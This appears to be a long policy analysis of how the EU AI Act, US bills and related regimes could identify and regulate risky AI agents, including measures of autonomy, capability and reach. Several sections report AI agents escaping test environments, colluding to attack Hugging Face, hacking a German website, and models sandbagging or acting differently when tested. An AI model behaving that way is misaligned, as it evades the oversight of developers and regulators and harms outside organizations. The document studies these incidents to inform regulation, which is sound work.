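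### What a score would add

Annex XIII and the Basel score both combine several kinds of evidence, but they have little else in common:

| | Bank score | Annex XIII |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 13 amounts | Seven criteria, some of them not numerical |
| Weights | Fixed | None |
| Cut-off | 130 | None |
| Judgment | Exceptional, after the calculation | The whole decision |
| What the authorities publish | Scores, banks' figures and a list of banks | A list of models, subject to trade secrets |
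| Who can change the criteria | The Basel Committee | The Commission, by delegated act |

To see what this means for a provider, take two invented models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | 8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Autonomy and tools | Works alone for hours and can make payments | Answers questions and has no tools |
| Business users in the EU | 2,000 | 15,000 |

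Model B used more computation and meets the presumption in point (f), while Model A looks more worrying under point (e). The annex does not settle which is the better candidate for designation. Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment", so the Commission could designate both, either or neither. It would have to justify each designation separately, as the US Financial Stability Oversight Council had to do for MetLife.

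The lack of a formula has one advantage for regulating agents, which is that the Commission can require both wide use and autonomy. A weighted sum would not require both, because a high score on one could make up for a low score on the other.

The Commission can also make Annex XIII more precise, because Article 52 empowers it to adopt delegated acts "specifying and updating" the criteria. It could probably use this power to name an autonomy test and a result that counts as high, or to set a figure for the number of end-users in point (g). It is less clear whether the Commission could add a new criterion, such as the number of copies of an agent running at once. A delegated act under Article 52 could not change the definition of systemic risk, because that is in Article 3.

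### The scientific panel

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel. It appointed the panel in June 2026, according to its announcement *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel has 60 members, the maximum allowed, who serve renewable two-year terms. Most work in universities, according to the Commission's *AI scientific panel*. The members chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning.

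The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the rules for the panel. Members may not work for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. At least four-fifths must be nationals of EU or other European Economic Area countries.

Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can issue an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions of Article 51. The alert must set out the facts and the reasons for it. The process has four steps:

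1. Members prepare an alert, which they may do on their own initiative.
2. A simple majority of all members votes for it. With 60 members, that means at least 31 votes, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against.
3. The AI Office evaluates the alert within two weeks of receiving a complete one. If it asks for more information, the two weeks do not start until the panel has supplied it.
4. The AI Office either uses its powers, for example to demand documents or evaluate the model, or closes the alert.

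An alert therefore does not bind the Commission, which can ignore it or designate a model without consulting the panel. The panel's influence would come mainly from putting the concerns of 31 independent experts on record.

The panel may have difficulty getting evidence. A third of its members must authorize any request for confidential information from a provider, and the AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate. Even if the provider hands over the information, only the member leading the task and up to two contributors may see it. The other 57 members might then have to vote on an alert without seeing the most important evidence.

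### Do widely used lesser models escape?

Hacker and colleagues argue that both routes in Article 51 limit systemic risk to the most advanced models. Point (a) does this explicitly, through the definition of high-impact capabilities. The Commission uses the broader criteria in Annex XIII to decide whether a model presents systemic risk, but Article 3(65) limits systemic risk to risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models.

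A lot depends on the word "specific". Hacker and colleagues settle on the reading that the level of risk must be markedly higher in the most advanced models, but they also consider two others:

- The whole category of risk, such as help with cyberattacks, must be specific to the most advanced models. This would exclude many risks, because older models can also help attackers.
- The risk must come from capabilities that the most advanced models have, even if lesser models have them too. They would prefer this reading, but the Commission's guidelines point the other way.

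There is a good textual case against that conclusion. Article 51 refers to equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact, and the "or" would be pointless if only capabilities mattered. Recital 111 likewise says that a model should count if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". Points (f) and (g) of the annex measure only reach.

However, under settled EU case law, a recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it. Recital 111 also starts from the premise that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". The definition in Article 3(65) already includes reach as one way for a risk to have a significant impact on the EU market. A model with many users could satisfy that part of the definition and still fail the requirement that the risk be specific to advanced capabilities.

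The argument is therefore strong on the definition but too absolute about designation. The Commission could defend designating a model based on its reach, but the provider would have a serious argument against it, and no court has ruled on the question.

The argument also applies more to small models than to old ones. The compute threshold is fixed, so a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024 is still presumed to carry systemic risk after competitors have overtaken it. The models most likely to avoid this classification are those trained with less than 10^25 FLOP.

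Agents make this gap a bigger problem. Suppose thousands of companies use an agent built on a small, cheap model to pay their invoices, and it sometimes sends money to fraudsters. A more advanced model would probably make this mistake less often. On the reading that Hacker and colleagues think is correct, the risk would fail the test because the weaker model is more likely to make the mistake.

They also see a problem with the requirement of an impact on the "Union market". On a narrow reading, only economic effects count, which makes the term a poor fit for harms such as discrimination or damage to democratic debate. They prefer a broad reading in which the market includes the fundamental rights that EU law protects within it. The choice of reading may matter little for agents that handle money, but it could matter for an agent that screens public housing applications.

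One proposed remedy is to define systemic risk without reference to advanced models and then state separately which models trigger extra duties. Legislators could still use a compute threshold to identify those models.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation and require companies to reduce risks, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

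The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler reports. More than 30 providers received them, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their extra duties, so the AI Office was already treating some models as being in this category.

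The AI Office sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn, after AI agents at both companies had escaped from test environments and broken into other organizations' systems. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the office found the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026).

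The scientific panel contributed questions to these requests, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission asked the companies to disclose every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, Uuk notes.

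Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to models that are still in testing.

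All of this concerns whether companies have met their duties, not whether their models belong in the category. There is no confirmed case of the Commission designating a model under Annex XIII. It has had little need to, because the developers under most scrutiny train their leading models with far more than the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The first real test of point (e) would be a model below that threshold whose autonomy or tools make it dangerous.

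## Can a regulator measure autonomy, capability and reach?

A regulator could count an agent's users, permissions and unapproved actions fairly accurately if the companies that hold the records had to report them. Capability tests can rank models, but they go out of date within months. Measuring how much an agent can do by itself is hardest, and the best-known estimates may be wrong by a factor of two or more. AI companies also control most of the evidence, and outsiders rarely check it as thoroughly as auditors check a bank's accounts.

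Much of the groundwork comes from six studies that the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, published in October 2025. The European Commission (2025) presented them as evidence for its work on the AI Act, although they do not represent its position. Three of them cover reach, capabilities and safety tests.

### Counting the people who use a model

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. This includes people who type questions into a chatbot but not those who only read an article that a model wrote. If such readers counted, nearly every internet user would be within reach of every major model.

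Their main concern is bias. A slight political slant in one answer changes little, but across millions of conversations it could shift public opinion, even if the model is far from the most advanced. They expect this harm to be less severe than a catastrophe, but think it is almost certainly happening already.

Under their proposal, companies would report three figures each month for every general-purpose model they offer:

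- how many registered users sent it more than a set number of requests through an app or website;
- how many internet addresses did so, where the service doesn't require registration;
- how many customers did so through an API, the connection that lets other software use the model.

The minimum number of requests would be above one, to exclude people who try a model once, but low enough to include casual users. The regulator would then add up each model's figures across companies.

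The API figure causes the most trouble, because a single customer may be a student or a company whose own app has millions of users. Röttger and colleagues therefore put the duty on whoever makes a model available, including companies that build products on someone else's model. Take an invented example:

| Source of users | Monthly count |
|---|---|
| The developer's own chatbot | 3,000,000 |
| The developer's API customers | 2,000 |
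| A travel app that one of those customers runs | 4,000,000 |

The developer alone could report only 3,002,000 users. Adding the travel company's report brings the total to 7,002,000. This total counts people twice if they use both the chatbot and the travel app. Röttger and colleagues expect double counting to be negligible, which seems optimistic for a popular model that reaches the same people through many apps.

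Companies would have to report only above a certain number of users, probably in the thousands, which might cover hundreds of companies. A model's reach would count towards its classification only at a much higher level, perhaps millions of users. The study doesn't give exact numbers because nobody knows how many people in the EU use each model. Companies would report for several months before the regulator set the thresholds.

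A regulator could still miss a widely used model if its users were spread across many small products. If 5,000 companies each offered the same model to 900 people, the model would have 4.5 million users, but none of the companies would have to report under a threshold of 1,000 users.

Regulators have no good substitute for companies' own records of how much a model is used. Downloads and web searches measure popularity rather than use, and survey respondents often don't know which model they are using. Röttger and colleagues leave open whether the AI Act lets the Commission demand monthly reports.

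Like the DSA's user count, reach leaves out people who never use an agent but could be harmed by it. The study also excludes the use of models in critical settings such as infrastructure and finance. A regulator of agents would need another measure, such as the number of transactions or people affected.

### Testing what a model can do

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, in *A Proposal to Identify High Impact Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), turn the AI Act's comparison with the most advanced models into a number. They ran 33 models on four public tests: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), GPQA-diamond (very hard science questions), MATH-level-5 (mathematics) and HumanEval (programming). They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of results that best accounts for the differences between models.

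Each test result is a fraction between 0 and 1. To score a model, the study multiplies its science result by 3.27, general knowledge by 2.60, mathematics by 2.30 and programming by 1.98, then adds these up and subtracts 5.25. The regulator chooses a reference model, and any model that scores at least as high has high-impact capabilities. The study's example reference model, GPT-4o, scored 0.99. Eight models scored higher, and Mistral Large scored just below it, at 0.94.

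Testing would run in stages to save money. A model that scored below 65% on the general knowledge test would need no further testing. The rest would take screening tests in science and mathematics, and only those that passed would take the more expensive tests.

The weights reflect which test results tend to rise together, not how much harm each ability could cause. But the ranking changed little when the researchers removed any one test.

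Such tests quickly become too easy. Hobbhahn and colleagues would drop a test once the best three models came within one percentage point of its maximum, and they thought HumanEval might already be too easy by May 2025. They recommend updating the tests and the threshold every six months. The full set they propose includes two tests of agents, one on fixing software and one on machine learning engineering, but their worked example leaves out both, so it doesn't show how well the method would rank agents.

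In the same example, DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, ranked 31st out of 33 because it kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer. The researchers caught the error because they knew the model was more capable. A regulator might have accepted the same result for a less familiar model.

A model's capabilities alone don't determine how dangerous it is. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) therefore proposes combining capability tests with tests of whether a model tends to do harmful things. Every model would take cheap capability tests and checks for manipulation and loss of control. More capable models, and any model intended for a high-risk field such as medical diagnosis, would then take targeted tests, for example on cyberattacks or biological weapons. Including models because of their intended field would help with agents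 that run on weak models in sensitive settings.

Many of the necessary tests are not ready. Vanschoren describes the tests for manipulation and loss of control as early-stage. His only example for loss of control is a measure of the length of tasks an agent can complete, which is weak evidence of whether people can stop the agent.

### How long a task can an agent complete?

That measure is the time horizon, from the nonprofit evaluator METR, which introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR calculates it in four steps:

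1. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. For some tasks it has to estimate the time.
2. An agent attempts each task, usually six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent an even chance.

The curve can be written as:

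chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon and b is how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. If an agent has a horizon of 40 hours and b is 1, it would succeed 80% of the time on 10-hour tasks, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 24 minutes. A bank that wanted an agent to make payments would care more about the 24-minute figure. METR does not report 99% horizons, because measuring them accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

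METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can manage, not how long it can act autonomously. Agents typically finish tasks several times faster than people. The horizon also doesn't measure supervision, since someone could approve every step of an agent with a long horizon and leave one with a short horizon unwatched.

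METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models including GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models do less well when success is a matter of judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

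The estimates for individual models are imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. One reason was a shortage of long tasks with reliable human completion times. As of January, METR (2026) had measured those times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The November update added longer tasks, which should make the estimates more precise.

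*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that a systematic error in the human completion times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but would hardly change the doubling time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A tenfold increase in the horizon therefore doesn't always represent the same gain in ability.

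Time horizons also depend on the kind of work. METR (2026) found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that required the agent to operate a computer by looking at the screen. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates extrapolated from benchmarks with what OpenAI and Google report about their own research. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

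This imprecision is tolerable if the law uses the number as a cut-off. If horizons double every 3.6 months, an error by a factor of 2.3 would make the cut-off take effect about four months early or late, which is short compared with the ten months the Commission spent considering ChatGPT. But the measure is too imprecise to justify treating two competitors differently because one appears to be 20% ahead.

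### Approvals and permissions in real use

A regulator could also look at how much freedom people give their agents. The best public figures concern Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can ask its user for permission before it acts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that, from 14 August 2026, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in a mode where an automatic classifier checks actions instead of the user. Customers on enterprise and developer platforms still had to switch the mode on, though Anthropic planned to make it the default there within a month (Vonk, 2026, *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*).

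Anthropic's usage data suggest that human approval had already become a formality for many users. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 gives the details in 华尔街见闻's *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*:

- Users approved 97% of individual requests for permission, although they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them.
- A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off.
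- 62% of users had at some point switched the requests off or told the agent to stop asking about commands.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a programming session, it replaced one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89%. After more than 50 requests, the testers' rate fell to about 5%. Paid testers have less to lose than people working on their own files, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, but the gap is very large.

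The share of actions taken without human approval is easy to count but a poor measure of how well people control an agent. If a law used it as an indicator, a company could improve its figure by bringing back approval requests that users accept without reading. A better measure would be the share of dangerous actions that people or software stop. A regulator could test this as Anthropic did, by inserting fake dangerous requests.

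Permissions are easier to verify because they are written in settings files. But counting them isn't enough, because one broad rule gives an agent more freedom than dozens of narrow ones. Almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written standing rules that allow certain commands. Of these users, 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which has practically the same effect.

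Some of these measures describe the model, while others describe how a company or user has set it up:

| Measure | What it mainly depends on |
|---|---|
| Knowledge and reasoning tests | The model |
| Time horizon | The model and the software around it |
| Share of actions without approval | The product's default settings and the user's choices |
| Permissions | The user or the user's employer |
| Reach | How many products include the model, and how many people use them |

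The August change gave Claude Code more freedom by default without requiring a new model, so a regulator that tested only models would have missed it.

### A trial on one model: ESM3

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) applies the AI Act's criteria to ESM3, a family of models for designing proteins. A scientist supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model predicts the rest. The smallest version is free to download, while the two larger ones are available only through an API with safety filters. ESM3 is not an agent, but the paper is an example of applying several legal criteria to one real model.

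The researchers first asked whether ESM3 was dangerous enough to regulate. They divided a biological attack into seven steps and judged that the model could make four of them easier, including designing a pathogen and turning it into a weapon. They based these judgments on the model's documentation, not experiments. They cited other researchers who doubt that current biological tools add much real-world risk.

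They then compared ESM3 with the Act and the Commission's guidelines:

| Test | Result for ESM3 |
|---|---|
| Can other companies build it into their products? | Yes |
| Does it have "significant generality"? | Unclear: it does many tasks, but all of them concern proteins |
| Did training use more than 10^23 FLOP, as the guidelines expect of a general-purpose model? | Yes, on the paper's figures |
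| Does it generate language, as the guidelines also expect? | No, if this means human language |
| Did training use more than 10^25 FLOP, the level for presumed high-impact capabilities? | No |
| Does it handle a type of data that Annex XIII mentions? | Yes, biological sequences |
| Is it among the most advanced models of its kind? | Yes |

The last two answers favour designation, but the Commission may never consider them. Only a general-purpose model can be classified as carrying systemic risk, and ESM3 probably doesn't qualify as general-purpose under the guidelines because it does not generate language. An agent built on a specialized model, for example one that controls a power grid, could avoid designation for the same reason, however independently it acts.

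The guidelines are not binding, so the Commission could read "general-purpose" more broadly and then designate ESM3 under Annex XIII. Qureshi and colleagues consider this the easiest short-term remedy and would also like the Commission to revise the guidelines. Legislators could also amend the Act to allow the designation of models that are not general-purpose, but that would take longer.

Even the compute figure needs checking. The paper states that the smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, used 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP and 771 billion tokens. The usual rule of thumb gives a much lower figure:

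6 × 1.4 × 10^9 × 7.71 × 10^11 ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

That is about 165 times less. The same calculation gives 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP for the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters, so the published figure probably belongs to that version. If so, the version that anyone can download also falls below the guidelines' threshold of 10^23 FLOP.

The assessment does not cover ESM3's autonomy, access to tools or number of users, so the parts of Annex XIII that matter most for agents have not yet been tried.

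### Who checks the figures?

Banks' accounts follow common standards, and outside auditors check them. Supervisors can inspect the records behind the figures banks report. Transactions between banks also appear in both banks' records, because one bank owes what the other is due to receive.

AI companies have much more control over what outsiders learn. METR had unusually good access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers. METR could at least disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. In an earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish.

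Some figures come only from the company itself. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes measuring how well people oversee the company's agents. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organizations work inside the company and monitor such figures, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. That would be closer to an audit, but it would be voluntary.

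Test results also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. METR chooses a scaffold after trial runs with each model and adjusts it to remove spurious failures. For example, it slightly modified its usual scaffold for two OpenAI models, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Such adjustments help show what a model can do but make models harder to compare. Hobbhahn and colleagues would specify a basic set of tools for everyone, which is fairer but could underestimate an agent that comes with better software. For a law on agents, it makes more sense to test the product as customers use it and to repeat the test when the software changes.

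A model that recognizes a test may also act more cautiously than it would in real use, or hide an ability. Hobbhahn and colleagues discuss companies that deliberately make their models underperform. They suggest looking for statistical signs of this, relying on whistleblowers, and using the regulator's own result if it is substantially better than the company's. Whistleblowers would be little help if a model underperformed without its developer's knowledge. Banks have an incentive to shrink their derivatives before the reporting date, but the derivatives do not change because a regulator counts them.

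Records of real use are less prone to this problem because they cover what agents did on actual tasks. Some could also be checked against a second set of records, as banks' debts can. For example, a developer and a travel company it bills would both know how many requests the company has paid for. If the company reported 10,000 users but paid for enough requests to serve millions, a regulator could spot the mismatch and ask why.

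## Should the rules attach to the model, the agent, the service or the company?

How an AI agent behaves depends on its model, the software around the model, its permissions and the number of copies running. Often no single company controls all four. Existing rules designate banking groups, online services or AI models, and none of these units fits an agent well. While a developer is still testing an agent, the company is the most practical unit to designate. Once customers are using the agent, the finished product is a better guide to its risks than the model inside it.

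### Three regimes, three units

A company always ends up with the duties, since nobody can fine a model. But authorities measure different things to decide which companies those are:

| Regime | What authorities measure | Who has the duties |
|---|---|---|
| Basel rules | A whole banking group, including its foreign subsidiaries | The group |
| DSA | One online service | The company that provides the service |
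| AI Act | One general-purpose model | The company that provides the model |

The unit that the rules attach to affects how a company could stay below the cut-off. A bank can't lower its score by moving business into a subsidiary, because the score covers the whole group. But a company with three online services of 20 million EU users each has no very large service, even if together they reach 60 million different people. Likewise, two models trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each are below the AI Act's compute threshold, even if the same company sells both.

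An advantage of narrow units is that they keep heavy duties away from a large company's minor products. A small forum does not take on the duties of a social network just because the same company owns both.

### Where an agent's behaviour comes from

If a company builds an agent on someone else's model, EU law has both the model and the agent to regulate, and they may have different providers (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, *AI Agents Under EU Law*, 2026).

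Suppose a software company builds an invoicing agent on a large developer's model and sells it to a bank. The developer trained the model, and the software company wrote the tools. The bank decides whether the agent may pay €100 or €100,000 without approval, and whether to run one copy or 5,000.

How well an agent performs also depends on its setting. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a vending machine. An improved version did much better than the first in Anthropic's offices, but at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. This is only an anecdote, but a regulator that had tested the system in Anthropic's offices would have overestimated it.

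How to count copies is also unclear. If a company starts 5,000 copies of the same software, a regulator could count one agent or 5,000. Counting one would hide the scale, but counting 5,000 would mean keeping a register of things that may exist for only a few hours. It seems better to treat the product as the unit and the number of copies as an indicator of scale.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 joined the attack. The test involved tens of thousands of agents running on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model.

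OpenAI ran these agents itself, so they had no outside users to count toward a DSA-style threshold. A rule that applies only once a company releases a model would not have covered any that were still internal. Testing one agent at a time would also have understated the danger, because METR found that the agents did things together that they could not have done alone.

All the agents belonged to OpenAI, though, so a rule that covered the whole company could have covered them all. That is a good argument for attaching the rules to the company during testing. It is weaker for agents on the market, where thousands of customers may each run a few copies.

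In another incident, in May, OpenAI agents hacked a German website and used it as a message board, as Irwin reported in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (2026), citing Reuters. In September, AI companies disclosed more breaches of outside systems during testing, some involving government websites, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

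### Does the AI Act cover models in testing?

The European Commission reads the AI Act as covering a model's whole lifecycle. In its 2025 guidelines, the lifecycle begins with the main pre-training run and includes the provider's later work on the model, before and after release. Article 55 supports this reading because it requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. Article 52 also requires some providers to notify the Commission before training is complete.

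Legal scholars doubt that the Act covers models that are not yet on the market, and its text supports that doubt. Under Article 2, the Act applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, but not to research, testing or development before that point. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

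Article 2 keeps "testing in real world conditions" within the Act, but the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment. An agent that escapes from a simulation reaches the real world, but its developer never meant to test it there.

The choice between the two readings matters less for a model that the company later releases. After release, the Act plainly applies to the provider, and the Commission can argue that the duty to assess risks from development covers earlier tests. If a model never leaves the company, those who doubt that the Act applies have the better argument, because the model does not seem to meet the Act's definition. The Act might therefore cover one of the models in OpenAI's test but not another.

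The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their agents' escapes, but this does not settle the question, and no court has ruled on it.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models partly avoids the dispute. Providers that sign it commit to a process for deciding whether they may develop, deploy or keep using a model, as Gardhouse and colleagues explain. However, signing is voluntary.

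### What the model's developer can do best

Some dangers are easier to deal with once, in the model, than separately in every product that uses it. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of preventing a model from revealing sensitive training data. If 3,000 companies build agents on the same model, one change by its developer can protect the customers of all 3,000. The developer also usually has more expertise and money than those companies.

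A widely used model can also be a single point of failure. Hacker and colleagues describe how a biased language model could spread the same errors through hiring, lending and content moderation. A regulator that examined each product separately might think these errors were unrelated.

The difficulty is that a model's developer cannot foresee every combination of tools, settings and surroundings. Under the Code of Practice, developers have to test their models with tools and surrounding software, and consider failures of coordination or collusion with other AI systems. They must always assess four risks:

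- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation.

This makes the tests more realistic, but the developer chooses the tools for the test, and customers may later connect quite different ones.

### The agent as a finished product

A rule for the whole product would cover the tools and default settings that a model test can miss. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as trained parameters and their architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface. Under these definitions, the way an agent asks for permission is part of the system, so Anthropic's August change to Claude Code's default settings would have counted as a change to the product.

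A Chinese court drew a similar line in a case about an app called AlienChat. It convicted the app's developers of producing obscene material. Sun and colleagues explain that the court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because other parts of the app had elicited the material.

But companies can dispute where a product begins and ends. Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, answered privacy complaints by arguing that its algorithm was separate from its database. An agent company could try something similar by selling the model, tools and memory as three products. The law would need to treat components as one product if companies sell them for use together.

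The AI Act already regulates whole systems, but its strictest duties depend mainly on what a system is for. Nannini and colleagues classify an agent that ranks job applicants as high-risk. In their classification, a coding agent mainly has transparency duties, though cybersecurity law also applies if its code goes into certain products. The classification reflects how sensitive a decision is rather than how independently the agent acts, so the recruitment agent faces stricter duties even if it only produces a ranking and the coding agent can run programs and change a company's cloud infrastructure.

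Agents with no single purpose are harder to classify. Under draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer is not enough if the provider's other materials suggest such uses. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU has delayed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

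Nannini and colleagues argue that a provider's first task is to make a complete inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. A regulator could use it to distinguish an agent that drafts emails from one that moves money, even if both run on the same model. The inventory would have to stay current, which is difficult if an agent's behaviour changes during use. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the AI Act's requirements.

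### The company

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies its rules to developers. A "frontier developer" is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The heavier duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

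New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Gardhouse and colleagues describe the California and New York laws as moving the trigger away from the technology and towards the developer. California has moved it only part of the way, since a company still has to train a large enough model to be covered. Three invented companies show the effect:

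| Company | Largest training run | Annual revenue | Status under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A develops models | 3 × 10^26 operations | $2 billion | Large frontier developer |
| B develops models | 3 × 10^26 operations | $200 million | Frontier developer |
| C runs a million agents on A's model | None | $2 billion | Neither |

Attaching rules to the company, which lawyers call entity-based regulation, has clear advantages during development. The company decides how securely to isolate a test, how many people monitor it and when to stop it. One set of duties can cover all of its models, including those it never sells. The company is also a more stable unit than its products, which may change every few weeks.

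The main disadvantage is that the size tests can miss dangerous agents. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that rules for large developers may miss highly capable agents from smaller companies. Such rules can also miss a large company like Company C, which can run a great many agents without training a frontier model.

Revenue is also a poor measure of a young AI company, which may spend billions before it sells much. The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft, would require more than $50 million in revenue even for the basic category of frontier developer. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, points out that the state laws use revenue only to identify large frontier developers.

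The definition of harm can also exclude agents. SB 53 addresses "catastrophic risk", which means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A break-in at one technology company would probably fall far below those thresholds. If Company C's million agents each lost $2,000 in separate transactions, the total would be $2 billion, but a court might not treat the losses as a single incident.

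### Regulating the activity instead

Global insurance supervisors tried listing individual companies and then stopped. In 2013 the Financial Stability Board named nine systemically important insurers, as it had done for banks. In 2019 the International Association of Insurance Supervisors adopted a framework for identifying risky activities and exposures across the whole industry as well as at individual insurers. The Board suspended its list and abandoned it in 2022.

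The change made sense because many medium-sized insurers that take the same risk can do as much damage as one very large insurer. The same could be true of agents. An activity-based rule might cover anyone who lets an agent make payments above €10,000 without approval, and require them to record each payment and have a way to stop the agent. The rule would apply equally to a bank, a start-up and a model developer, whatever model the agent used.

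Parts of EU law already work this way. Nannini and colleagues note that a finance agent becomes high-risk if it assesses people's creditworthiness, and comes under financial markets law if it gives investment advice. Gardhouse and colleagues also recommend paying more attention to agents' tools and permissions, and using contract law, tort law and financial regulation.

Regulating activities works best when legislators can list them in advance. A general-purpose agent may summarize reports in the morning and change a customer database by lunchtime, so its operator may not notice when a new rule begins to apply. The rules also have to cover what developers do before release. None of the agents in OpenAI's test had the task of attacking Hugging Face, but legislators could make running large cybersecurity tests a regulated activity, much as they regulate laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens.

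### The bills before Congress

Three major bills on frontier AI were before the US Congress at the start of December 2026, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None had become law. They combine the model and the developer in different ways:

| Bill | Main unit | When the rules begin to apply |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | The model | Before release, which would require approval |
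| SAFE AI Act | The model, with liability for its developer | Before a company deploys a model internally or externally |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | The developer | During development, since its definition of risk includes development and storage |

None of them makes the finished agent or the activity its main unit.

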